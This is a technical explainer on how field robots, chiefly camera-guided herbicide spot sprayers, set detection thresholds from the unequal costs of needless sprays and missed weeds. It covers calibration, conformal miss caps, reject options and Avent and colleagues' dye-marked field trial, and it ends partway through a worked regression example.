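# Asymmetric error costs in field robots: setting and checking the thresholds of machines that spray, weed, pick and inspect

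## How a field robot decides to act, and the two ways it errs

A field robot is a machine that works outdoors among plants or equipment, senses its surroundings with cameras or other sensors, and acts on what it detects without a person approving each action. The spot sprayer is the kind that grain and cotton farmers now buy in numbers. Like other crop sprayers, it carries a long boom of nozzles across the field, but it opens a nozzle only where it detects a weed. The older practice, broadcast application, sprays the whole field. Because weeds tend to grow in patches, much of that herbicide lands where there are none.

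A field robot can err in two ways. It can act when it shouldn't, for example by spraying bare soil, or fail to act when it should, for example by leaving a weed standing. A needless spray wastes herbicide and may hurt the crop, while a missed weed competes with the crop and may set seed. The costs of the two errors are seldom equal and do not always fall on the same person.

### Green on brown, green on green

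Simple spot sprayers have worked on fallow ground (land between crops) for several decades. Every green plant there is unwanted, so the sprayer only has to tell green from brown, a task weed scientists call "green-on-brown". Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* describes one such machine, the WEED-IT, which shines red light on the ground and measures the fluorescence from chlorophyll. Sprayers of this type have detected more than 95% of weeds.

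In a growing crop, the weeds and the crop plants are both green. Telling them apart, a harder task called "green-on-green", needs software that has learned from images what each looks like. *Commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) lists the obstacles: weeds and crops grow into and hide one another, the same weed species looks different from place to place, and the computers have limited processing capacity.

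In 2012 Blue River Technology, a Californian company, built LettuceBot, a towed machine that thins lettuce. Growers have to remove most young lettuce plants so that the rest stand about ten inches apart. According to DTN/Progressive Farmer's *Sense and Act Technology Brings Sharper Precision to Spraying* (2025), LettuceBot drew on a million lettuce images and took 10% of the market. See & Spray, which targets single weeds, followed in 2017, the year the tractor maker John Deere bought the company. Deere launched its commercial See & Spray in 2021. Its product manager told AgriNews (*Deere highlights updated sprayer technology*, 2026) that the system began with weeds in fallow fields and then moved to corn, soybean and cotton. The 2027 models add wheat, barley, canola, sugar beets and edible beans. Each new crop takes work, because a detection model that can tell weeds from soybean has not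 necessarily learned to tell them from beets. Avent and colleagues note that Deere runs different detection models for different crops.

The two tasks also differ in the harm an error can do. On fallow ground, a needless spray only wastes herbicide, because there is no crop to hit. In a crop, the harm depends on the herbicide. The soybean and cotton varieties in the trials by Avent and colleagues were resistant to the herbicide in the targeted nozzles, so spraying a crop plant was mostly a waste. A herbicide that the crop does not tolerate kills the plant.

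### From image to spray

A seedling of Palmer amaranth, a common and troublesome weed of American row crops, stands two centimeters high between two rows of soybean. As a See & Spray machine drives up the field, cameras on its boom continuously photograph the ground. According to John Deere (2025), the machine can travel at up to 15 miles per hour while its cameras take in more than 2,500 square feet of ground each second. At that speed the machine moves 22 feet each second, so the cameras together cover a strip nearly 115 feet wide.

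Processors on the machine then analyze each image. In the method Avent and colleagues describe, an algorithm estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to a weed, a crop plant or neither. Suppose the pixels on the amaranth seedling score 0.62 for weed, 0.30 for crop and 0.08 for neither. The weed score is no higher because the seedling is small and looks a little like a young soybean.

The computer then compares the detection's score with the decision threshold, the score a detection must reach before the machine acts. The seedling counts as a weed if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, in which case the sprayer passes over it as it would bare soil. This comparison reduces a graded estimate to a yes or a no, so later stages cannot distinguish a narrow yes from a confident one unless the designers pass the score along.

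If the answer is yes, the processors locate the weed and open every nozzle whose droplets can reach it. The choice depends on the type of nozzle tip and each nozzle's three-dimensional position at that moment. On Avent and colleagues' test rig, the nozzles were 38 centimeters apart, so even one open nozzle would wet far more ground than a two-centimeter seedling occupies.

Even after a sprayer detects a weed, a small timing error can make the spray miss, because at 15 miles per hour the machine covers a foot of ground in about 45 milliseconds. Kansas State University lists wind, droplet size, spray velocity and boom height among the factors that shift where the spray lands, and notes that faster travel and higher booms call for longer bands of spray. On some machines the operator sets that length. Washington State University (2025) reports experiments with a WEED-IT whose user sets a margin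 of 8 to 12 inches before and after each detected weed, separately from the detection setting. Some sprayers also switch to broadcast application when their cameras detect a large area of green, and continue until the boom has passed it.

*Robotic System with AI for Real Time Weed Detection, Canopy Aware Spraying* (2025) presents a research sprayer with four nozzles whose valves adjust their output to the leaf area in the image, rather than only opening or shutting. It also notes that many studies measure detection alone and never connect it to a working nozzle. Detection scores from those studies therefore don't measure how well a machine sprays.

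### Four outcomes

Each time the machine passes a spot, there are four possible outcomes, because a target may or may not be there and the machine may or may not act.

| | Weed present | No weed present |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine sprays** | Right action (true positive) | False positive: herbicide on bare soil or on crop alone |
| **Machine does not spray** | False negative: the weed goes untreated | Right inaction (true negative) |

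A false positive is most usefully defined as any action a robot takes without a real target, whatever the software mistook for one. Kansas State University uses the term only for a crop plant that the software mistakes for a weed. That definition is too narrow for counting costs, because herbicide on bare soil costs as much as herbicide on a soybean leaf.

Defining errors by the robot's action also matters because the action doesn't always match the detection. Avent and colleagues point out that a small weed may be sprayed only because a larger neighbor triggered the nozzles. The farmer doesn't have to worry about that weed, even though the detector missed it. The reverse happens when the software finds a weed but the wind carries the spray past it.

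*Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) describes a prototype for rice paddies that detects both weeds and rice plants. It keeps any weed detection that scores above 0.15 and any rice detection above 0.25. Both thresholds are set low so that the detector misses as few plants as possible, and a second module removes false detections before any nozzle opens. In this design, a rice plant that the detector misses gets sprayed with herbicide, so a false negative of the rice detector becomes a false positive of the machine. The prototype is useful only as an example of this design, since its weed detector scored zero on the standard test of whether it located weeds accurately in the image.

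Two ratios summarize the outcomes. Precision is the share of the machine's acts that had cause:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

Recall is the share of the targets that the machine acted on:

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Neither ratio uses the fourth outcome, right inaction. This is an advantage for a sprayer, because clean soil has no natural units. A machine that crosses a clean acre with every nozzle shut has been right once or a million times, depending on how finely the acre is divided. Any score that included those successes would be high even if the machine missed most of the weeds.

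Recall and precision are each easy to maximize alone. A sprayer that keeps every nozzle open all day has 100% recall, and one that fires only once in a whole field, at a large thistle, has 100% precision.

### Why the threshold trades one error for the other

In practice, the scores of weeds overlap with those of crop plants and soil. A weed seedling half under a soybean leaf may score 0.4, and an oddly lit soybean leaf 0.6. Wherever the threshold is set, some weeds score below it and some crop plants or clods of soil score above it. A threshold could avoid all errors only if every weed scored higher than every crop plant and clod of soil.

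An invented example shows the exchange. A strip of field holds 100 weeds, and the same sprayer crosses it at two thresholds.

| Threshold | Weeds sprayed | Weeds missed | Needless sprays | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 60 | 61% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 88% | 70% |

Raising the threshold removes 50 needless sprays and adds 25 missed weeds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on both the counts in the table and what each needless spray and each missed weed costs. A short formula gives the best threshold from the ratio of those two costs.

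For any detector, lowering the threshold can only add actions, so recall and the number of false positives each rise or stay the same. Precision usually falls, though not necessarily at every step. When Avent and colleagues set the threshold to zero, their sprayer treated the entire area, as in broadcast application. Better cameras or a better-trained model can reduce both kinds of error at once by separating the scores of weeds and non-weeds more clearly, which changing the threshold cannot do.

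Operators rarely see the threshold itself. They choose a sensitivity setting, and higher sensitivity means a lower threshold and more spraying. Deere's sprayers offer five levels, and software updates may change the threshold behind each one. Kansas State University describes the low-threshold end as the choice for efficacy and the high-threshold end as the choice for savings. This setting is different from "sensitivity" in medical statistics, which is another name for recall, a measured result. The recall at a given sprayer setting depends on the weeds in the field.

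### Other machines, other acts

Laser weeders, robotic hoes, harvesters and inspection robots follow much the same chain up to the threshold but differ in what they do next. A laser weeder is slow because it must hold its beam on each plant until the tissue burns. On the prototype in *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025), the detection rate fell from 87% to 85% as the speed rose from 30 to 50 centimeters per second, and even the higher speed is less than a tenth of what a See & Spray machine can reach. A robotic hoe runs a blade along the crop row and swings it aside for each plant that the software recognizes as crop, so it cuts any crop plant it fails to recognize. A harvesting robot grips and detaches one fruit at a time, and cannot put an unripe one back. An inspection robot only raises an alarm, so a false alarm wastes the time of whoever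 goes to look.

### How widely farmers use them

Almost all the adoption figures come from John Deere, which sells the machines. It reported use on more than one million acres in 2024 (*See & Spray™ Customers See 59% Average Herbicide Savings in 2024*, 2024). For 2025, it reported more than five million acres, an average cut of nearly 50% in non-residual herbicide, and savings of nearly 31 million gallons of herbicide mix. PNW Ag Network put the number of machines in the field at over 1,000.

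Deere & Co. reports that use of See & Spray grew in 2026, but no acreage figure is available for the year. On the company's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, the head of its agriculture division said that customers were using the system on "significantly more acres" than a year before and saving more than 50% of their herbicide. About a third of the North American sprayers then on order for the 2027 model year included See & Spray, and the company expected the system's share of factory orders to nearly double. *Inside John Deere's tech innovation strategy* (Daily, 2026) also lists growing adoption of See & Spray among the company's advances of the year.

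Five million acres is still small compared with American farmland. USDA (2026), the US agriculture department, estimates this year's plantings at 95.3 million acres of corn and 85.4 million of soybean, and five million is a little under 3% of that total. The true share is probably lower, because Deere's figure also includes Canada, cotton and fallow ground, and the company does not say whether it counts a field twice when a farmer sprays it twice.

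Deere's 50% saving applies only to non-residual herbicides, which kill weeds that have already come up. It leaves out residual herbicides, which stay in the soil to stop seedlings from emerging and have to cover the ground whether or not a camera finds anything there. The volumes look plausible. At a 50% saving, 31 million gallons over five million acres implies a broadcast rate of about 12 gallons per acre, which is ordinary for this work.

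Herbicide savings measure only how much the sprayer held back, so a nozzle that stays shut over a weed saves as much as one that stays shut over clean soil. Deere's 2025 pricing was also based on unsprayed area, charging American customers $5 for each in-crop acre left unsprayed and $1 for each fallow acre. Under that plan, a higher threshold brings Deere more revenue and leaves the farmer with the missed weeds, although the operator chooses the sensitivity.

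In Sprayers 101's *Green-on-Green in Ontario*, Todd Frey, a contractor who sprays other farmers' fields, chose medium sensitivity for a See & Spray machine on 125 acres of his own corn. The machine's record of where its nozzles had opened showed that it had treated 25.8% of the field, but the record cannot show how many weeds stood in the rest. A quick look from the field's edge would not have been enough to tell either, because visual scouting had underestimated the weeds, some of which were hidden in the stalks of the previous crop.

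## Setting a threshold from the costs of the two errors

Setting a threshold starts with listing the errors the machine can make and, for each one, who bears the loss, when, and what remedy they have. The answers depend as much on the tool as on the detector.

| Error | Who pays | When | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spraying bare soil or a crop that tolerates the herbicide | The farmer, in herbicide | The same day | None, but the loss is small and known |
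| Cutting or burning a crop plant | The grower, in lost produce | At harvest | Replanting, if it is early enough |
| Leaving a weed | The farmer, in yield and in later weeds | At harvest and for years afterward | A second pass while the weed is small |

Being able to correct an error reduces its cost but doesn't eliminate it. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* calls a missed weed recoverable and herbicide on a rice plant irreversible. Recovering from a missed weed requires driving the field again, so the cost of missing it includes that second pass and the yield lost to weeds that the second pass also misses.

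### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a target is really there, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. A machine that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. A machine that holds back is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the better choice whenever its expected cost is no higher:

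(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives the threshold:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the same rule in a more general form, with a separate cost for each of the four outcomes. The threshold depends only on the cost ratio r = C_FP / C_FN. It equals r / (1 + r), so doubling both costs leaves it unchanged.

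C_FN must be net of the cost of acting. If a weed would take 21 cents of yield and a squirt of herbicide costs 1 cent, missing the weed loses 21 cents but saves 1 cent, so C_FN is 20 cents. Subtracting the herbicide cost hardly changes the threshold here, but it matters when that cost is close to the yield loss. If the weed would take only 1.5 cents of yield, C_FN is 0.5 cents and the threshold is 0.67, but without the subtraction it would be 0.4. If the weed would take less than 1 cent, C_FN is negative and the sprayer should not spray even a plant that is certain to be a weed.

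Elkan attributes mistakes of this kind to measuring costs from different baselines, and gives an example from a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. In the dataset's cost table, refusing a good customer costs a bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs it 0, although the bank has lent nothing in either case and its cash position is the same. Elkan recommends counting every outcome as a gain or loss from the state just before the decision. For a sprayer, that state is a full tank and an untreated patch of ground.

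Two examples with invented figures give very different thresholds. In a soybean crop that tolerates the herbicide, a needless spray costs 1 cent and a missed weed costs 20 cents, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 20), or 0.048. The sprayer should open a nozzle even when the chance of a weed is one in twenty, because 19 needless sprays cost less than one missed weed. In lettuce, a robotic hoe that cuts a crop plant destroys 50 cents of produce, while a missed weed costs 5 cents, so the threshold is 50 / (50 + 5), or 0.91.

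Counting errors gives the same verdict. In the previous section's invented strip, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cut needless acts from 60 to 10 and raised missed weeds from 5 to 30. At the prices just given, the errors cost:

| Threshold | At the sprayer's prices | At the hoe's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.60 | $30.25 |
| 0.8 | $6.10 | $6.50 |

The same detector should run at the lower of these two thresholds on the sprayer and at the higher one on the hoe.

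If a planned second pass kills three of every four weeds that the first pass missed, a missed weed costs a little over 5 cents instead of 20, and the sprayer's threshold rises to about 0.16.

The best threshold also depends on whose costs go into the formula. Deere's 2025 fee, for example, was $5 per unsprayed in-crop acre. If the herbicide costs $15 an acre (an invented figure), a needless spray costs the farmer $10 an acre, because it avoids the fee. The farmer's best threshold is then a third lower than it would be without the fee. A contractor who charges by the acre loses no yield to a missed weed, and might reasonably choose a different threshold unless the contract says otherwise.

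### The ROC curve and the base rate

The formula applies to one detection at a time. To compare whole machines or sensitivity settings, engineers often use a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots recall against the false positive rate, which is the share of target-free places where the machine acts. Each threshold gives one point on the curve. For a sprayer, it makes sense to count the patch under each nozzle as one place.

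Lowering the threshold moves the machine up and to the right along the curve. Suppose a small step raises recall by ΔR and the false positive rate by ΔF. If b is the base rate, the share of patches that hold a weed, the step saves b × ΔR × C_FN per patch and costs (1 − b) × ΔF × C_FP. Further steps pay until the two amounts are equal, which happens where the slope of the curve is

ΔR / ΔF = (1 − b) / b × C_FP / C_FN

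In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett derive this slope and apply it to a case with five negatives for every positive. If both errors cost the same, the best point is where the slope is 5, on the steep part of the curve where the machine rarely acts. If a miss costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the slope falls to 1/5 and the best point is much farther to the right.

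The base rate appears in the slope but not in the formula for p, because a true probability already takes it into account. A detector's score, however, reflects the base rate of the images it learned from. Elkan gives the correction for a field with a different base rate, b′. It is simplest in odds, meaning p / (1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

If a model's scores are correct probabilities for a set of images half of which show weeds, a score of 0.5 means a 5% chance of a weed in a field where 5% of patches are weedy. The table applies the correction to the soybean sprayer, with the two errors still costing 1 cent and 20 cents.

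| Patches with a weed | Slope at the best point | Lowest raw score worth spraying |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

An operator who moves from a weedy field to a clean one should therefore lower the sensitivity, if each missed weed costs the same in both. A missed weed may cost more in the clean field, because the few weeds left there can refill the seedbank, the store of living weed seeds in the soil. The correction also assumes that only the proportion of weeds to clean patches has changed, and that both still look as they did in training.

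Nobody knows these costs exactly, but the choice of classifier rarely depends on such precision. Provost and Fawcett let the cost of a false alarm vary from $10 to $20 and the cost of a miss from $200 to $250. With five negatives per positive, the slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and one of their classifiers is best over the whole range. Only its threshold needs tuning, between roughly 0.04 and 0.09.

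A slightly wrong threshold also does little harm, because acting and holding back cost nearly the same when the probability is close to the correct threshold. With the soybean figures, leaving a patch unsprayed costs about 1 cent more than spraying it if the chance of a weed is 10%, and 9.5 cents more if the chance is 50%. Setting the threshold at 0.1 instead of 0.048 therefore adds little cost unless faint detections are very numerous, but leaving it at a default of 0.5 is expensive.

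### When scores are not probabilities

A detector's score can be used as the probability in the formula only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the detections scored 0.8 are correct. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), researchers have found neural-network detectors to be miscalibrated even on images like those they were trained on.

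Miscalibration can cancel the benefit of a well-chosen threshold. In a medical screening example from *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026), a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/3. One group of patients has a true probability of 0.40 and should count as positive. An overconfident model, which pushes its estimates toward 0 and 1, gives them 0.229. That is below 1/3, so they still count as negative, as they would with a threshold of 0.5.

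A threshold also does not carry over from one detector to another. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 images. At a threshold of 0.5, one missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. In general-purpose vision models that users direct with a text prompt, the same object may score 0.78 under one prompt and 0.15 under another (*Does Your VFM Speak Plant?*, 2026). A software update that replaces a sprayer's detection model can likewise change how much the machine sprays, even if the threshold stays the same.

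The usual fix is to recalibrate the scores. A person labels a fresh set of detections as right or wrong, and isotonic regression replaces each score with the share of correct detections at about that score. The method merges neighboring groups where the share would otherwise fall as the score rises, so a higher score never means a lower probability. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that the remaining calibration error shrinks toward zero as the labeled set grows. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) compared recalibration methods by how much they improved decisions, and found that isotonic regression gave the largest gain and took the least computing time. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) cites a test in which isotonic regression also outperformed a detector with calibration built into its training. For most machines, isotonic regression is therefore enough,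 and further effort is better spent on the detector.

Averaging several predictions for the same image can also improve calibration. *WeedsGalore* (2025), which presents a set of drone images of maize, reports a test in which a model analyzed each image several times with parts of the network randomly switched off. On images with five color channels, averaging the results cut the calibration error by more than half.

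Low thresholds need extra checks. The standard measure, expected calibration error, averages the gap between scores and frequencies over all detections, and a detector's many near-zero scores can dominate that average. The soybean sprayer's scores need to be accurate between about 0.02 and 0.10. Checking that range takes many labels, because among 200 detections with a true rate of 5%, the number of real weeds could easily be anywhere from 4 to 16. The software may also discard weak detections before they reach the threshold. Sandireddy gives 0.25 as a common fixed cutoff, and a sprayer with that cutoff could never act on a detection scored 0.048.

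Engineers can set a threshold without probabilities by trying many thresholds on labeled images, adding up the cost of the errors at each, and keeping the one with the lowest total. This works as long as the detector ranks weeds above non-weeds, even if its scores are poor estimates of probability. SLDS LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university lecture slides, applies the method to German loan data. The formula gives a threshold of 0.75 for that data, but for one popular type of model the threshold with the lowest cost was substantially different. The slides recommend using separate validation data, because a threshold chosen on the training data may overfit.

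All these repairs depend on the field resembling the labeled images. Calibration often fails under distribution shift, when the conditions in which a model is used differ from those it learned from, and *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that it is difficult to restore without labels from the new conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews two studies of detectors in changed conditions. In one, most of the detector's errors were missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

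A detector that stays accurate in new conditions may not stay calibrated. In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) distorted images of cauliflower and sweet pepper and compared many versions of their models. The versions that best preserved accuracy were not those that best preserved calibration. A buyer who sees a good detection score in a new region therefore cannot assume that the old threshold still suits that region.

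### When one cost ratio is not enough

A farmer may lose far more to one weed than to another, so each species has its own threshold. Elkan makes the same point about credit card transactions, where the threshold varies because approving a fraudulent purchase costs the bank the amount of the purchase. Suppose a squirt still costs 1 cent and, to invent two figures, missing a Palmer amaranth costs 40 cents net and missing a chickweed costs 2 cents net. The thresholds are then 0.024 for Palmer amaranth and 0.33 for chickweed.

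When the species is uncertain, the sprayer should compare the expected damage with the price of the squirt. Say a seedling has a 2% chance of being Palmer amaranth and a 10% chance of being chickweed, and is otherwise soybean. Neither probability reaches the threshold for that species. The full damage is 41 cents for Palmer amaranth and 3 cents for chickweed, so the expected damage is 0.02 × 41 + 0.10 × 3, or 1.12 cents, which is more than the squirt costs. A system that checks one species at a time would wrongly leave the seedling unsprayed. If large weeds do more damage, uncertainty about size can be handled the same way.

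A detector may need different score thresholds at different distances from the camera, even when the error costs are constant. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) proves that the best threshold varies with distance if the same score corresponds to a different probability for far objects than for near ones.

A nozzle often covers several plants, so the decision to spray applies to the whole patch. Four separate plants that each have a 2% chance of being a 20-cent weed fall below the 0.048 threshold individually, but together they make 0.08 expected weeds, which is enough to justify the squirt. Overlapping detections of the same plant must count only once. Sandireddy tested a related method for alarms, which combines an image's three strongest detections into the probability that at least one is real. When both detectors were limited to missing at most 5% of fires, this method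 raised fewer false alarms than using the strongest detection alone.

Nozzle width changes the costs of both errors. Salazar Gomez, Darbyshire and colleagues (2021), in *Towards practical object detection for weed spraying in precision agriculture*, simulated one to four nozzles across each image of a Belgian sugar beet field. With a single wide nozzle, one detector's spray covered every weed but also 84% of the ground. With four narrow nozzles, it covered 79% of the weeds and 26% of the ground. Wide nozzles waste more herbicide on each false positive, but they also hit weeds that the detector missed, which makes a false negative less costly. The simulation left out wind and the time valves take to open.

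The same simulation shows why a standard accuracy score is a poor guide to which detector to buy. With three nozzles, the most accurate detector covered 89% of the weeds and sprayed 33% of the ground. Another covered 86% of the weeds and sprayed 17% of the ground. Whether covering three more weeds in a hundred is worth nearly twice the herbicide depends on the cost ratio and the number of weeds.

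Some costs build up over years. A missed weed that sets seed adds to the seedbank, so C_FN should include the later losses as well as this season's. Leaving them out sets the threshold too high.

Other costs, such as an injury to a person, have no agreed price. One option is to start with a proposed threshold t and calculate the ratio it implies between the cost of a needless act and the cost of a miss, which is t / (1 − t). A threshold of 0.5 treats both errors as equally bad, 0.25 treats a miss as three times as bad as a needless act, and 0.8 treats a needless act as four times as bad as a miss. This helps because people can often recognize an absurd ratio even when they cannot price an injury.

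The rice prototype uses thresholds of 0.15 for weeds and 0.25 for rice. If the scores were probabilities, these thresholds would correspond to a missed weed being almost six times as costly as a false weed detection, and a missed rice plant being only three times as costly as a false rice detection. Yet the prototype's designers consider damage to the rice the worse error, which is a reason for a lower rice threshold. A veto forbids spraying wherever the software recognizes rice, but it doesn't protect the plants that the software misses.

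### A cap on one error

If the cost of one error is hard to estimate, it may be easier to agree on a limit for how often that error occurs. Provost and Fawcett describe the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which caps the false positive rate and maximizes recall within that cap. A farmer more often wants the reverse, a limit on missed weeds with as little spraying as possible.

Sandireddy's procedure for capping misses needs only labeled images that contain a target. The engineer scores n of them, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the score in position α × (n + 1), rounded down, where α is the acceptable miss rate. With 199 images and a cap of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new target comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it lands below the threshold at most 5% of the time. This is a form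 of conformal prediction, a family of methods that provide guarantees without requiring calibrated scores.

In Sandireddy's test, the 5% cap led to thresholds of 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other. Both detectors met the cap on average, as they did with caps of 10% and 1%. But for the first detector, tightening the cap from 5% to 1% raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.2% of the images without fire or smoke. If one image in a thousand shows a fire, each additional fire detected would come with about 1,800 additional false alarms. A cap therefore implies how many extra false alarms are acceptable to detect one more fire, and whoever chooses the cap should calculate that number.

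Some targets produce no detection. A few of Sandireddy's missed images scored zero, so lowering the threshold cannot catch them unless the machine raises an alarm at everything.

In *Uncertainty Guarantees on Automated Precision Weeding using Conformal Prediction*, Melki, Bombrun and colleagues (2025) applied a 10% cap on missed weeds to 510,600 images from 21 European farms. Some of the team work for EXXACT Robotics, which develops spraying systems. Before the cap, their model recognized 82% of the weeds. With the cap, the simulated sprayer treated 90% of the weeds. It sprayed 40% of the images, although only 29% contained a weed, and so used 60% less herbicide than broadcast application. Stricter spraying rules cut herbicide use by up to 76% but treated only 70% of the weeds.

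With the same thresholds, the average share of weeds treated on ten farms whose images the model had not learned from was again about 90%, but it ranged from 78% to 94%. A good average doesn't help the farmer whose sprayer treats only 78%. Waste varied even more. On one farm, the sprayer would have treated 69% of the images when only 24% had weeds. These results come from images, without spray drift or a field test, so a real sprayer would probably do somewhat worse.

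The average miss rate can also stay under a cap while the rate for one class exceeds it. Under Sandireddy's 5% cap, both detectors missed more than 8% of the images that showed only smoke, and lower miss rates on easier images offset this. The smoke misses mattered most because smoke is often the first sign of a fire. *Group-Conditional Conformal Prediction via Quantile Regression Calibration for Crop and Weed Classification* (Melki, 2023) found that an overall guarantee does not hold for every group of soil and weather conditions, and proposes calibrating for each group. That requires labeled images from every group, which a manufacturer may not have for a new region.

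The first step of the method in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) sets a threshold so that the detector keeps at least as many detections as there are real objects. This step's guarantee covers only the number of detections, so on a sprayer, ten detections of clods in a patch with ten weeds would satisfy it.

### Putting the costs into training

Engineers can also build the cost ratio into training, either by giving some examples more weight or by changing the number of examples in each class. Elkan proves that, for a learner that normally decides at 0.5, they must multiply the number of negative examples by t / (1 − t), where t is the desired threshold. For the soybean sprayer, that means keeping one non-weed example in twenty.

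Elkan nevertheless advises against rebalancing the training examples, because it has little effect on what Bayesian classifiers and decision trees, the two kinds of model the paper analyzes, learn. He recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterward, through the threshold. Neural networks learn differently, but this approach is practical for them too, because an operator can move a threshold in seconds when herbicide prices change, while changing the training weights means retraining the model.

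Weighting also makes it easy to count the same costs twice. The rice prototype gives weeds triple weight in training, to penalize missed weeds, and then uses a low weed threshold of 0.15. In an ideal learner, triple weight would turn a true probability of 0.056 into a score of about 0.15, so the prototype's threshold would correspond to a true probability of only about 0.056.

### A third option

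A machine that is unsure whether to act or move on can take another image, ask a person, or fall back on treating everything. *Removable Defects* (2026) traces this idea to the reject option that Chow described in 1957 and 1970, and stresses that the point at which a system hands a case over is an economic quantity that must change with the stakes.

Suppose the third option costs R and always leads to the right act. It is the best choice when R is less than the expected cost of acting, (1 − p) × C_FP, and also less than that of holding back, p × C_FN. This gives a band of probabilities:

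R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

With the lettuce figures and a second look that costs 1 cent, the hoe should cut at once above 0.98, move on below 0.20 and look again in the band between. A second look is worthwhile only if it costs less than C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN), the expected cost of an error at the threshold. This limit is about 4.5 cents for the lettuce hoe but only 0.95 cents for the soybean sprayer. There is little reason to have someone check a single doubtful weed for the sprayer, because spraying it costs a cent.

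Real second looks are less reliable than this. Another photograph from the same angle may repeat the same mistake, and a person can answer only a limited number of questions. Provost and Fawcett consider a staff that can handle a fixed number of cases, where the system should pass on the best set of that size. For a robot, the most useful questions are those whose answers would save the most money, which are not always the ones with the highest scores.

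Setting aside doubtful cases does not catch confident errors. *CropCop* (2026), a model that recognizes plant diseases and other conditions, declined the roughly 5% of test images it was least certain about and was 99.67% accurate on the rest. Declining 20% barely improved that accuracy. Some of the model's errors had confidence scores above 0.99. The paper does not propose its thresholds for use in the field, where such errors may be more common.

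Treating everything is a sensible fallback only when a needless act does less harm than a missed one. A spot sprayer with a muddy camera can switch to broadcast application and lose one day's herbicide saving. *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more gradual version for automated driving, lowering the threshold as the image gets worse so that the car is less likely to miss a pedestrian. The same adjustment on a lettuce hoe would destroy crop whenever dust covered the lens. The hoe's safe fallback is to lift the blade and leave the weeds for a later pass.

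## Measuring what a spot sprayer's sensitivity setting does in the field

To apply the cost formula to a real sprayer, a farmer needs to know how many weeds the machine hits and how much clean ground it sprays at each sensitivity setting. Deere's display gives no hit rate for any of its five settings, but researchers can measure one in a single season. Avent and colleagues did this in 2022. At the time, they found no published work on how Deere's settings affect the detection and spraying of different weeds.

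### Blue dye on marked weeds

The trial consisted of 11 experiments, five in soybean and three each in corn and cotton, in Arkansas, Illinois, Indiana, Mississippi and North Carolina. The researchers used fields with natural weed populations and sprayed plots about 30 meters long at 14, 21 or 28 days after planting. Some plots received a broadcast application, and others received spot spraying at the highest, medium or lowest sensitivity. In 2022, these sensitivity settings corresponded to decision thresholds of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The researchers treated broadcast spraying as a threshold of 0 in their analysis.

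Before each pass, the researchers put numbered stakes beside individual weeds, aiming for at least ten per plot. They recorded each weed's species, height and width, and whether it stood in the crop row or between rows. They also checked that the stakes did not trigger the nozzles. The herbicide contained blue dye, so as soon as the sprayer had passed they could return to each stake and record the weed as hit if it had dye on it and missed if it did not.

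This tests the whole machine, because a weed stays clean whether the detector missed it or the spray landed beside it. It doesn't test whether the herbicide kills the weeds it hits.

The researchers analyzed 7,164 of the 7,971 weeds they marked. They left out weeds over 25 centimeters, which the sprayer never missed, and species with too few misses to model, such as common cocklebur (no misses among 52 plants). The hit rates therefore describe weeds that are somewhat harder to hit than the average weed in those fields.

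The sensitivity setting affected the chance of hitting a weed more than any other factor recorded. For a pigweed (a group that includes Palmer amaranth and waterhemp) 2.5 centimeters tall and wide, standing between soybean rows, the chance of being hit was 91.1% at the highest sensitivity, 73.3% at medium and 53.2% at the lowest.

### Working out one prediction

Those percentages are predictions from a logistic regression, not raw counts. The model adds up a contribution from each feature of the weed and its surroundings, then converts the total, L, into a probability:

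p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

Anyone reusing the coefficients needs to know how the model codes categories such as crop and row position. The software must have used a code of +1 and −1, so a weed in the row gets −0.146 and a weed between rows gets +0.146. The odds of a hit are then e^(2 × 0.146), or 1.339, times as high between rows as in them, which matches the odds ratio Avent and colleagues report. They describe a 0-or-1 code, in which a weed between rows gets nothing, but that would give a ratio of e^0.146, or 1.16. With the +1 and −1 code, soybean, which has no published coefficient, gets the negative of the sum for corn and cotton, or −0.111.

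For the small pigweed at the highest sensitivity, the sum is:

| Term | Contribution to L |
|---|---|
| Intercept | 4.154 |
| Soybean | −0.111 |
| Pigweed | −0.456 |
| Between rows | +0.146 |
| Height: 2.5 cm × 0.0628 | +0.157 |
| Width: 2.5 cm × 0.1398 | +0.349 |
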